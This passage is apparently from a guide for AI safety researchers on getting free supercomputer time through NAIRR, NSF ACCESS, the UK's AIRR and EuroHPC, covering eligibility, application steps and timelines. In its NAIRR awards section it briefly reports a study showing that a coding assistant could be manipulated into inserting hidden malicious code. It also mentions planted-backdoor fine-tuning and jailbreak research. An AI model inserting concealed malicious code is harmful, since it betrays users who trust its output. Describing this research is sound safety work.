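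A funder could combine the two approaches by opening one cloud account, paying the bill, and letting approved researchers start machines when they need them. One engineer could maintain shared software and models, and the funder would pay for few idle GPUs. The funder would need to set a spending limit for each user, and researchers might still find no machines available during a shortage. This is probably a better choice than a permanent cluster if the researchers use GPUs in bursts. A cluster makes more sense for an organisation like the Center, whose own staff can use the GPUs when outside demand is low.

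## United States: the National AI Research Resource and NSF ACCESS

American researchers can get free time on federally funded supercomputers without needing a developer or charity to pick their project. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, supports two programmes that award this time. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) accepts only projects that involve AI, and it also offers software and company credits. ACCESS is open to every academic field and requires less paperwork for small requests. Neither programme accepts unaffiliated researchers.

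### From pilot to national programme

NAIRR gives researchers a single application for machines that universities and national laboratories already run, as well as for resources contributed by companies and non-profits. It has no supercomputer of its own. A federal task force recommended a pilot in 2023, and President Joe Biden then launched it through an executive order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot opened in January 2024. President Donald Trump later revoked the order, but NSF kept the pilot running.

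No law yet establishes NAIRR. In 2026, four senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would do so, but Congress had not passed the bill when FedScoop reported on it. Without such a law, a future administration could probably shrink or end the programme fairly easily.

In March 2025, NSF was working with 12 federal agencies and 26 private-sector and academic partners on the NAIRR pilot, according to the University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025). A year later, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported 13 agencies and 28 private contributors. Red Hat Research Quarterly, a software company's magazine, values the private contributions at about $100 million. Most of that is presumably services rather than cash, so the figure depends heavily on how they were priced.

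The government-funded machines are large by academic standards. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related chips. The biggest are Vista in Texas, with 608, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. Older A100s are also available, including 400 on Delta and 360 on Jetstream2. NAIRR users share some of these machines with researchers who get time through ACCESS.

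The pilot supported 35 projects in its first round, in May 2024. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that contributes privacy software, reports more than 250 research projects after the first year, and NSF reported over 800 by September 2026. These counts exclude rejected applications, so they don't show how hard it is to get an award.

On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination and services rather than GPUs. If spent on GPUs, it would rent 1,360 H100s around the clock for about 13 months at $2.74 an hour each. The two centres will build a single national portal for finding and requesting resources, and will provide training and technical support (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). They will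 also move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent programme.

The new centre had changed little for applicants by late 2026. Neither Bruch nor NSF gives a launch date for the portal or announces new eligibility rules. Between the first call in 2024 and January 2026, NAIRR had made more important changes by extending projects from six months to twelve, adding a quick Start-Up track and rewriting its list of preferred topics.

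The handover could still disrupt applications. The pilot's main call stays open only until the pilot ends or its partners have committed all their resources, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page. The most detailed account of the process dates from January 2026, so applicants should check the NAIRR website before they start writing.

NSF is also planning regional centres through its $100 million State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, which will initially support up to ten groups of universities, state governments, companies and philanthropists. The partners will pool resources to build and operate the machines, while NSF pays for coordination and training. The hubs may eventually give researchers another place to apply, but an individual can't use the programme to request GPU time for a project.

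### Credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies

NAIRR applicants can request credits for closed models as well as GPU time. In January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies offering access to their models. This makes NAIRR useful for black-box research, and especially for projects that need both credits and GPU time, since one proposal can cover an open-weight experiment on a supercomputer and a follow-up test on a commercial model.

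The awards may also be much larger than the $1,000 that each company usually gives directly. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a talk on how to apply (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), presents a request for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens as an excellent example. The team that made the request runs a public data service and expected to use 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. That comes to $1,375 a month at the GPT-4o prices the team quoted, although the request gives $1,335. The full $16,000 would pay for running the 2,000-prompt test described earlier about 570 times on GPT-6 Sol.

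The companies have less control here than in their own programmes, because peer reviewers assess each proposal. But every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources, so a company may see a plan to expose faults in its own model. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from non-government partners, but this doesn't help those who need the company's credits.

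Contributions from three major cloud providers, Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, were on pause in January 2026. Michael and Middelkoop had already listed the same three as paused in late September 2025. In January, researchers could still request commercial cloud resources from Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park, or IBM and its partners. It is unclear whether any of the paused contributions has returned. NSF mentioned more than 25 private partners in its September 2026 announcement but didn't name them.

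### A full application, step by step

NAIRR accepts proposals for its standard research awards at any time. Dahan and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The applicant submits a project description of up to three pages. It covers the scientific goal, the computing required, any help the team needs from a provider's staff, and the team's readiness to start. The applicant adds a CV and references as separate documents.
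2. Two or more reviewers assess the proposal, depending on its size and complexity. Reviews take place roughly once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
3. The matching committee assigns each selected project to a machine or service. It may change the amount or the resource if the reviewers suggest it or the preferred machine is full.
4. NAIRR notifies successful applicants within three months.
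5. The provider sets up the team's accounts, which takes one to three weeks.

Access could therefore take almost four months, though it may be much quicker. Under ALCF's timetable for the call that opened in May 2024, NAIRR decides by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th. An applicant who met that deadline could be running jobs three to five weeks later. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* also says that reviews generally finish within a month. But a finished review doesn't guarantee a match with an available machine, so a researcher with a conference deadline should plan for the longer wait.

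Teams must use their resources within 12 months. NAIRR advises them to apply only when they can start immediately, because reviewers assess readiness. A team still collecting its data would be wise to wait. The principal investigator must submit brief progress reports and a final report, and can request more computing time through a process similar to the original application.

Requests can be large. Another example that Michael and Middelkoop praise is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different type of AI chip. The GPU-hours alone are more than four times the upper estimate given earlier for a typical published project.

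A few applicants may prefer a Deep Partnership, in which a company works closely with a research team and may offer specialised resources. Each partnership has its own topics, deadlines and expectations. A partnership could suit a project that needs a company's engineers, but a standard award would usually be better for a safety researcher who wants some independence from industry.

### The Start-Up track

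The Start-Up track is for researchers who need to test their code or estimate how much computing a larger project will take. Applicants fill in an online form and can attach a one-page document. NAIRR reviews the request within two weeks and, if it approves, gives the team a capped amount of computing on a single resource for up to three months.

A Start-Up award is the better starting point for many first-time applicants. Reviewers of a full proposal expect estimates based on earlier runs, which are hard to produce without a suitable GPU. A team could use a Start-Up award to fine-tune one model with a planted backdoor, record the GPU-hours, and then request enough time to train thirty. It could also find out whether its software works on the machine before committing to a year-long plan.

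A Start-Up award can be enough for a complete study. A Cornell University team used one for KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests how well AI systems tie and untie knots, and presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. NSF featured this project to publicise NAIRR, so its success may not be typical. The three-month limit would also make it hard to add experiments after peer review.

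### Who can use NAIRR

The principal investigator and every other user must do the work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, which rules out an American at a British university. American citizenship is required only for a few resources at restricted federal facilities, so a Brazilian doctoral student at an American university can apply for the rest.

Eligible organisations include universities, non-profits, government agencies and federally funded research centres. ALCF also lists start-ups and small businesses that have federal grants. Other companies may be eligible, but they should ask first.

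Graduate students can lead a NAIRR project if they have a letter from their advisor, according to Idle Words. This makes NAIRR more open to students than programmes that require a faculty member as principal investigator. NAIRR only considers requests sent from an institutional email address, not from a personal account such as Gmail.

Under these rules, a staff researcher at an American AI safety non-profit can apply without a university partner, whatever the organisation's size or sources of funding. Every user needs an eligible organisation, so independent researchers would have to obtain a genuine post or affiliation before applying or joining someone else's project. They may want to ask NAIRR whether a short fellowship or visiting position is enough.

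NAIRR also requires teams to make their research products openly available, and it publishes the principal investigator's name and details of the project and allocation. Most academic safety work can meet these conditions. Like Foresight's open-source rule, they are more awkward for work on jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, so researchers in those areas should find out before applying whether they may withhold the most harmful details. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot required all results to be "open and publishable".

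### The place of safety in NAIRR's priorities

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in early 2024, was mainly for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". It gave five examples of suitable aims, including testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them against adversarial attacks, and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. Projects in other fields, such as healthcare, were a secondary priority.

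That emphasis lasted a few months. In the call that opened in May 2024, NAIRR listed eight general focus areas and five in specific domains. Safety appeared in one of the 13, in the phrase "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". The other domain areas covered medicine, manufacturing, the environment, and systems such as farming and the electricity grid (University of Rhode Island, *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*, 2024).

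By September 2025, NAIRR had replaced this list with six focus areas, and the word "safety" no longer appeared. The closest area was "advancing AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The other five covered automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and training. Dahan and colleagues presented the same six areas in January 2026.

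The new wording probably matters less for some safety projects than for others. Interpretability is named, and work on jailbreaks or backdoors fits easily under security. NAIRR's examples of suitable projects also include benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust". But a proposal on scalable oversight or AI control would need to explain the connection, perhaps by describing the work as a way to establish when people can trust a model.

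A strict reviewer could also expect a project to contribute both to scientific discovery and to interpretability, security or trust, since the first focus area joins them with "and". Applicants can reduce this risk by releasing useful software or data, because open-source AI tools, models, datasets and methods are a separate focus area. Projects outside all six focus areas can still receive awards, but as a secondary priority.

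NSF may have shifted away from the word "safety" because of the change of administration, or because it wanted to attract a wider range of sciences. Safety had already lost its leading position in May 2024, while Biden was still president, so the change of administration can't explain all of it. The subject remains among NAIRR's official aims. In September 2026, Bruch listed advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust" as one of its four goals.

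### Safety projects that received awards

Safety projects have received NAIRR resources from the start. The Department of Energy named AI safety and deepfake detection among the priorities when it announced the first 35 awards in *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). According to NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs Delta and DeltaAI, early projects included work on the safety and security of language models.

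The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, uses DeltaAI to let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. NSF doesn't say how many GPU-hours the project uses. Interpretability researchers who only need to inspect a model's activations may be able to use this service instead of applying for GPUs.

In the other project, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. They found that such attacks were possible. NSF doesn't state the size of this allocation either, or which machine the team used.

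Doctoral students at the University of Utah have also used DeltaAI, according to NCSA, to test the reliability and trustworthiness of compressed language models, which developers have shrunk to run on less hardware. For anyone planning a similar project, the list of previous awards on the NAIRR website is a better guide to a realistic request than the few projects NSF has chosen to promote, because each entry includes the resources allocated.

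### The four ACCESS tiers

ACCESS doesn't require a project to involve AI or match a list of priorities, so it's a good alternative for safety researchers whose topic fits poorly with NAIRR's focus areas. It also offers some of the same machines as NAIRR. Idle Words calls ACCESS the best place for doctoral students to start and recommends Delta and DeltaAI.

The programme has four tiers, described in ACCESS's *Project Types*. It awards the lower three in ACCESS credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. One credit equals roughly one hour on a single processor core, so an hour on a GPU takes many more. On Jetstream2, one credit converts to one unit of computing, according to *NSF ACCESS & Allocations* from the training site Life Sciences ML on Jetstream2. In an example for teachers, Dahan and colleagues use a rate of 32 units an hour for half an A100. A whole A100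 would then take about 64 credits an hour, the rate behind the estimates in the table.

| Tier | Maximum award | Approximate A100-hours on Jetstream2 | Proposal | Review | Who may lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | 6,250 | Short overview | Check of eligibility and suitability | Graduate students and above |
| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | 23,400 | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability | Graduate students and above |
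| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | 46,900 | Up to three pages | Panel judges merit | Postdocs and above |
| Maximize | No fixed credit limit; awarded as time on specific machines | Varies | Up to ten pages | Panel judges merit | Postdocs and above |

For most safety projects, Discover offers the most compute for the effort of applying. A one-page proposal could provide about 23,400 A100-hours, twice the upper estimate of what a typical published paper uses. Even Explore would cover a lot of fine-tuning, and Jetstream2 describes the paperwork for it as an abstract and a few standard items. Both tiers accept requests at any time, and a researcher can start with Explore and move up later.

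ACCESS issues half of a project's credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of no more than three pages. A new Discover project would therefore begin with 750,000 credits, or about 11,700 A100-hours at the Jetstream2 rate. Each machine has its own exchange rate, so researchers should use the online calculator before deciding which tier they need.

Researchers who have credits may still not get time on the machine they want. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, the organisation that runs the machine can change or decline an exchange if the work is unsuitable or the machine is too busy. This is most likely to affect researchers who want the newest GPUs. It helps to choose a second machine in advance and check that the code runs on it.

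Graduate students need their advisor's support to lead an Explore or Discover project. The rules once limited Discover to students who had won an NSF fellowship or an honourable mention (Johnson, *Expanding ACCESS to Students*), but they no longer do. Undergraduates can join a project but can't lead one.

Staff at American non-profits can lead projects too. The main rules don't say whether someone at a non-profit who has no doctorate may lead an Accelerate or Maximize project, so anyone in that position should ask the help desk. ACCESS excludes people who are retired, self-employed or otherwise without an institution, and they can't use someone else's allocation either. In September 2025, ACCESS began to require an institutional email address that matches the person's stated affiliation, according to its *Important update* (2025).

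ACCESS is more flexible than NAIRR about foreign collaborators. The principal investigator must be at an American institution and play a real part in the research, but can usually add colleagues abroad who aren't covered by federal restrictions on certain countries and organisations. A joint project between an American university and a British safety group could use ACCESS, but its British members would be ineligible for NAIRR.

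Researchers can apply to ACCESS without a grant, but they can then hold only one allocation, whereas funded researchers can have one for each grant. If outside reviewers have already judged the research on its merits, ACCESS doesn't repeat that assessment. Otherwise its own reviewers consider the scientific case, and they scrutinize larger requests more closely. Safety researchers funded by a charity should explain how the charity reviewed their proposal, because not every grant will count.

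Projects without a peer-reviewed grant last 12 months, and ACCESS can extend them a year at a time, up to five years, if they stay within the credit limit. Projects with a peer-reviewed grant can run for as long as the grant does. When the allocation ends, researchers lose any unused computing time.

Few safety projects will need Maximize. It accepts proposals only every six months, and the ten-page proposal takes far more work than a Discover request. A team that needs it can start on a smaller tier while waiting for the next round and use the results to support its proposal.

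## United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource

Researchers in Britain can apply for free time on two national supercomputers through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The government pays for the machines, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, handles most applications. Awards have ranged from 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, but in November 2026 only the two application routes with the smallest awards were open. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

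### Isambard-AI and Zenith

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. In November 2025 it ranked 11th in the TOP500, an international list of the most powerful supercomputers, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running continuously, it would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours would occupy the whole machine for less than two hours.

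Zenith, at the University of Cambridge, uses AMD's MI355X GPUs and succeeds Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs. The companies that built Zenith claim it has six times Dawn's performance (National Technology News, *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*). UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its notices to applicants on 15 October 2026, so older guides may describe hardware that applicants can no longer request.

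Applicants choose one machine. Isambard-AI is the safer choice for most short projects because custom code written for Nvidia chips may need changes before it runs on Zenith. Some software still needs rebuilding for Isambard-AI, because the GH200's CPU uses the Arm design. Zenith's advantage is memory. An MI355X has 288 gigabytes, so fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights would take at least four of them, compared with fourteen H100s.

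### The routes, from smallest to largest

| Route | Award | Time to use it | Intended applicants | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Researchers at UK organisations | Open, no closing date |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Small and medium businesses | Open, no closing date |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | Researchers at UK organisations | Closed 16 January 2026 |
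| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated | Researchers in priority sciences | Closed 21 December 2025 |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated | UK start-ups | Round closed |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Researchers and developers in priority sciences | Closed 17 July 2026 |

In November, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page linked to guidance for only Gateway and Rapid Access. A safety researcher who didn't work for a business and needed more compute than Gateway provides therefore had to wait for another call, for which the government had not announced a date.

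The size of the closed calls reflects government policy. In the July 2025 *UK Compute Roadmap*, the government promised to favour "big bets over small wins" and not to spread capacity thinly. It kept a general track for short projects and new users, and planned structured calls for science in priority fields.

### How Gateway works

UKRI describes Gateway as a route for first-time users and for people who want to test their code before applying for more. The steps below follow UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* notice for Gateway, as updated in October 2026:

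1. The project lead fills in a form on the AIRRPortal website and uploads two documents. One covers the organisation and its costs, and the other answers the questions that UKRI scores. UKRI rejects applications that contain links to outside web pages.
2. A member of the delivery team gives the application a light review, which covers its use of AI, its expected outputs and its fit with government policy.
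3. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers and aims to award hours every two weeks. The amount available depends on how many Gateway projects are already running and how busy the machines are.
4. Applications in the top tier come first. If there aren't enough hours for all of them, UKRI chooses partly at random and gives priority to people who haven't used AIRR before. Any hours left over can go to the middle tier, again partly at random.
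5. The successful lead receives an offer letter, completes an equality monitoring form and then gets a link to the project. UKRI estimates that access comes about a month after submission.

The hours become available as soon as UKRI approves the project, and the project lead can't defer the start. Applicants may name a preferred start date up to a month after submission, but UKRI promises only to try to meet it. It grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. Applicants should therefore have their code, data and team ready before they apply.

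A project can get one top-up of 50%, or 5,000 GPU-hours on a full award. To qualify, the team must have used more than 90% of its original hours and have enough time left to use the extra ones. Using all 15,000 hours within three months means running an average of almost seven GPUs day and night. A team that spends the first month fixing its software will probably not qualify for the top-up.

### What partial randomisation means for an applicant with a deadline

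Under partial randomisation, reviewers decide which applications are good enough, and the funder draws lots between some of them. The usual argument is that reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one but are poor at ranking proposals of similar quality. A draw also takes much less time than a longer review. However, a very good proposal can fail by chance.

Suppose UKRI has enough hours for ten awards in one batch and puts sixteen applications in the top tier, four of them from new users. If the new users all go first, the other twelve applicants each have a 50% chance of getting one of the six remaining awards, and the middle tier gets nothing. These numbers are invented because UKRI's notice doesn't give success rates or explain how much priority new users receive. But a researcher's first Gateway application probably has better odds than later ones, so it makes sense to save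 it for a project that is ready to run.

UKRI doesn't carry unsuccessful applications over to the next batch, so applicants must apply again, and each attempt can take up to a month. If each application has a 50% chance of success, someone who applies three times has a one in eight chance of failing every time. Researchers can submit as many applications as they like, as long as each stands on its own, so someone with two separate experiments can apply for both.

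This makes planning for a conference awkward. Suppose a paper is due at the end of May and needs six weeks of experiments. An applicant who submits in mid-March should get access in mid-April, just in time, but has no room for a second attempt. Submitting in mid-January leaves time for two more attempts. However, if the first application succeeds, the three months run from mid-February to mid-May, and the hours will have expired by the time the conference's reviewers ask for further experiments.

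The earlier date is still the better choice, because unused time at the end is less harmful than having no GPUs at all. A team that can't risk losing the draw should plan a smaller version of the experiment that it can run on other hardware.

### Rapid Access for small businesses

Rapid Access provides twice as many hours as Gateway in half the time. UKRI aims to review applications every week and give successful businesses access within two weeks of submission, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* notice for this route. The notice doesn't mention tiers or a draw. The rules on deferral and top-ups are the same as for Gateway, so a business could use up to 30,000 GPU-hours in three months.

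The applicant must be a micro, small or medium business registered with Companies House, the UK's company register. The route supports developing AI products before they reach the market, and its list of eligible activities does not include fundamental research. A start-up building a tool that monitors AI agents would fit. Many British charities are also registered companies, but a safety charity without a product should ask UKRI before relying on this route.

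### The larger calls and their dates

All the larger calls had fixed closing dates, and some were open very briefly.

| Call | Opened | Closed | Days open | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI launch opportunity | 30 June 2025 | 7 July 2025 | 7 | Not stated |
| Innovator | 7 November 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 70 | 16 February 2026 |
| AI for Science | 21 November 2025 | 21 December 2025 | 30 | Not stated |
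| AI open access | 4 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 43 | 24 August 2026 |
| Cloud pilot | 17 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 7 | August 2026 |

The UK government opened the AI open access call on 4 June 2026. Anyone who applied that day waited at least 81 days for access, while those who applied on the last day could start 38 days later at the earliest. A 38-day wait is only slightly longer than Gateway's, for an award up to 140 times as large. The long wait is for a call to open, and a researcher who misses one can't know when the next will be. Keeping a draft ready would help, especially for calls that last a week.

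UKRI budgeted 2 million GPU-hours for the Innovator call, enough for 13 to 40 projects. It expected applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. Others could still apply, but UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* explains that UKRI would treat their first month as a trial. It would hold back the full award until they had shown that their work was feasible and could scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Using that many in a month takes about 14 GPUs running day and night, which is hard for a team new to the machine.

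The open access call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That would cover five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. The UK government's *AI open access call* did not require a trial month, but applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research now depended on more of them. A completed Gateway project would be good evidence of both.

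In both calls, applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Under the open access rules, each applicant received up to five proposals to review, and anyone who missed the review deadline had their own application rejected automatically. UKRI assigned proposals so that reviewers' scores couldn't affect the ranking of their own applications. It then used tiers and partial randomisation, as it does for Gateway, but only among applications that had passed a quality threshold.

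UKRI and the government also reserved the right to pause these larger projects when urgent national work needed the machines. They promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The Gateway notice has no such clause.

The cloud pilot was for small and medium businesses that would rather use a commercial provider. The government planned to give around 20 projects up to £400,000 each in cloud credits, and to hold a ballot if too many applied, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call*. The government may run further rounds. In July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was planning to add a cloud service to AIRR, according to DSIT's *AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

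### Who can lead a project

Independent researchers will find Gateway hard to use, even though UKRI describes it as open to "individual research". The project lead must have a contract with an eligible organisation, and the contract must last longer than the project. Every team member also needs a personal email address from their organisation, and UKRI doesn't accept Gmail.

Under UKRI's guidance, eligible organisations include charities, non-profits, registered businesses of any size, universities, research institutes and NHS bodies. A researcher employed by a small AI safety non-profit can therefore lead a project without a university partner. For someone with no employer, the simplest solution is probably a contract of four months or more with such a non-profit. Setting up a one-person company would provide a registration number and an email address, but UKRI might question a contract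 between a researcher and their own company.

Gateway has no minimum academic rank. A doctoral student who has a stipend but no employment contract can ask whether the stipend is enough to qualify, or have a supervisor lead the project. The Innovator and open access calls required academic leads to be lecturers or the equivalent. UKRI counts research software engineers as academic staff, so they can lead projects on the same terms as other researchers.

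Organisations outside academia may also have to share the cost. Britain limits public subsidies, and free computing counts as one. UKRI therefore caps the share of a project's eligible costs that the computing can make up:

| Type of work | Micro or small organisation | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 35% | 25% |

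At the market rate of $2.74, a full Gateway award is worth $27,400, though UKRI may value the hours differently. A small company doing industrial research would need total project costs of at least $39,100, including about $11,700 of its own. For experimental development, its own share would rise to about $33,500. UKRI welcomes software development and AI training for staff as project costs, so an engineer's time on the project could probably cover much of the company's share.

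The caps apply to charities as well as businesses if the work falls into one of these categories. Fundamental research is exempt, but according to the government's overview, last updated in June 2026, only research organisations can do it through Gateway. UKRI's newer notice lists fundamental research without that limit. A safety charity should ask UKRI how it would classify the project before it budgets.

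### Safety and the science priorities

Most safety projects fit Gateway better than they fitted the large calls. UKRI's examples of suitable Gateway topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, explain their decisions clearly, or detect and reduce bias. Work on jailbreaks or backdoors fits the first example, and some interpretability research fits the second. UKRI says its list is not exhaustive.

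The open access call was much less suitable. Its six priorities were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, and reviewers judged each proposal partly on how well it matched these priorities. The last was the only realistic choice for most safety researchers, and it included "development of novel algorithms and software tools". A study of how to supervise AI agents that plan laboratory experiments would have fitted well, but a study of why chatbots deceive their users would have had to rely on the phrase about algorithms and tools.

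Applicants reviewed each other, which may have made this harder. A safety proposal could easily have gone to specialists in fusion or medicine, who might not know which safety questions are important. The government hasn't published the results by topic, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

The Innovator call used a broader test of whether a project could advance the understanding of AI or benefit research, society, the economy or the environment. Safety work could meet that test directly. But the government moved the Innovator topics into the open access call, under AI for scientific discovery, and has not offered another general route of that size since January 2026.

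Earlier calls didn't have a safety theme either. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) had the same scientific priorities as the open access call. Its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) covered fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. A safety project could have applied under the first or last, though the government was especially interested in embodied AI, such as robots.

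This is a change from the original plans. The October 2023 grant terms for Isambard-AI, in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, say the machine should support research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". They also mention research by universities, non-profits and public bodies more generally. Almost 60 projects got early access to the first part of the machine in early 2025 and used about 100,000 GPU-hours. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) lists AI safety research among them. The average was about 1,700 GPU-hours per project, far below the Gateway limit.

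### Time reserved for the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, does have guaranteed time. The government promised it priority access to AIRR when it was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The *UK Compute Roadmap* turned this into a dedicated track and let the Institute allocate its own share. By March 2026, the Institute was using Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced AI, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026).

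Neither the Roadmap nor the university gives the number of GPU-hours, and outside researchers cannot request any of them through AIRR. The Institute's own grant scheme, the Alignment Project, offers cloud and API credits instead. A researcher who joins the Institute or works with its staff might be able to use its share, but that would depend on the Institute.

The only other reserved track belongs to Sovereign AI, a government unit that supports British AI companies. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* includes "trust & assurance" among the areas in which start-ups could apply for up to 1 million GPU-hours. A company that tests or monitors AI systems might have qualified, but the round has closed.

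In that track's first three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's entire capacity, though start-ups may have asked for more than they needed because the computing was free. The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the amount set aside for them, which could leave less for everyone else until it adds more machines. It has promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

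## European Union: EuroHPC supercomputers and AI Factories

The EU gives away time on its supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body in Luxembourg. Small companies and start-ups can get approval for up to 50,000 GPU-hours in four working days, compared with two weeks for the British route for small businesses. University groups can't use the four-day route and must apply by a cut-off date, then wait between two weeks and six months, depending on how much compute they need.

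### The machines and the AI Factories

The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members govern EuroHPC, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). It had bought 12 supercomputers by April 2026, according to its announcement of a new call (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The four it offers for the largest projects are LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany.

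EuroHPC allocates from 35% of the time on the smaller machines to 50% on the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The host countries and their partners control the rest, so a researcher may also be able to apply for time on the same hardware through a national programme. The Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, for example, runs its own grant calls.

An AI Factory is a support centre built around a supercomputer suited to AI. It offers GPUs, staff, training and data, mainly for European companies, though scientists can use it too. By March 2026, EuroHPC had selected 19 Factories and 13 associated sites, called Antennas. Applicants request GPU time through EuroHPC's central calls.

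Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time goes to industrial innovation and up to 25% to AI for science. On a machine where EuroHPC controls half the time, that is at most 15% and 12.5% of the total. According to the call for AI in science, high demand can make some machines unavailable.

EuroHPC plans 15 new AI supercomputers and is choosing groups of companies to build "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI processors each. The two bidding deadlines in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) are 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, so these Gigafactories won't help anyone planning an experiment now.

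### The access modes

EuroHPC has eight access modes. Three are for industry, one is for AI in science, and four are older modes for supercomputing in any field.

| Mode | Applicants | Size | Length of award | Cut-off dates | Stated waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small and medium companies, start-ups | Small | 1 to 3 months | None | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small and medium companies, start-ups | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | None | 4 working days |
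| Large Scale | Companies | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Two a month | Not stated |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Varies by machine | 6 months | About every two months | 1 month after the cut-off |
| Benchmark | Academia, industry, public bodies | Fixed, for tests | 2 or 3 months | Monthly | 2 weeks after the cut-off |
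| Development | Academia, industry, public bodies | Fixed, for writing and improving code | 6 or 12 months | Monthly | 2 weeks after the cut-off |
| Regular | Academia, industry, public bodies | Large | 12 months | Two a year | 4 months after the cut-off |
| Extreme Scale | Academia, industry, public bodies | Very large | 12 months | Two a year | 6 months after the cut-off |

The waiting times in the table start at the cut-off, so the real wait can be much longer. In 2026 the Regular mode had cut-offs on 30 March and 4 September. A team that missed the first by a day could expect a decision in early January 2027, nine months later. Access can also come a little after the decision. In one 2025 round, EuroHPC JU planned to announce decisions at the end of July and start projects on 15 August.

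The same effect is smaller for AI for Science. Someone who just missed the cut-off on 30 June 2026 had to wait for the next on 1 September and might have got access at the start of October, three months after the missed cut-off. The last cut-off of 2026 is 11 December. The call page lists only one later date, 31 December 2033, which is presumably a placeholder. If EuroHPC repeats the 2026 pattern, the next cut-off will fall in late February 2027.

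Applicants should take deadlines from EuroHPC's own call pages, because dates on other sites can conflict. For the spring 2026 Extreme Scale deadline, IT4Innovations gave 4 May, while LUMI, the Finnish centre, gave 27 April. The calls close at 10:00 in the morning.

### Who the fast modes are for

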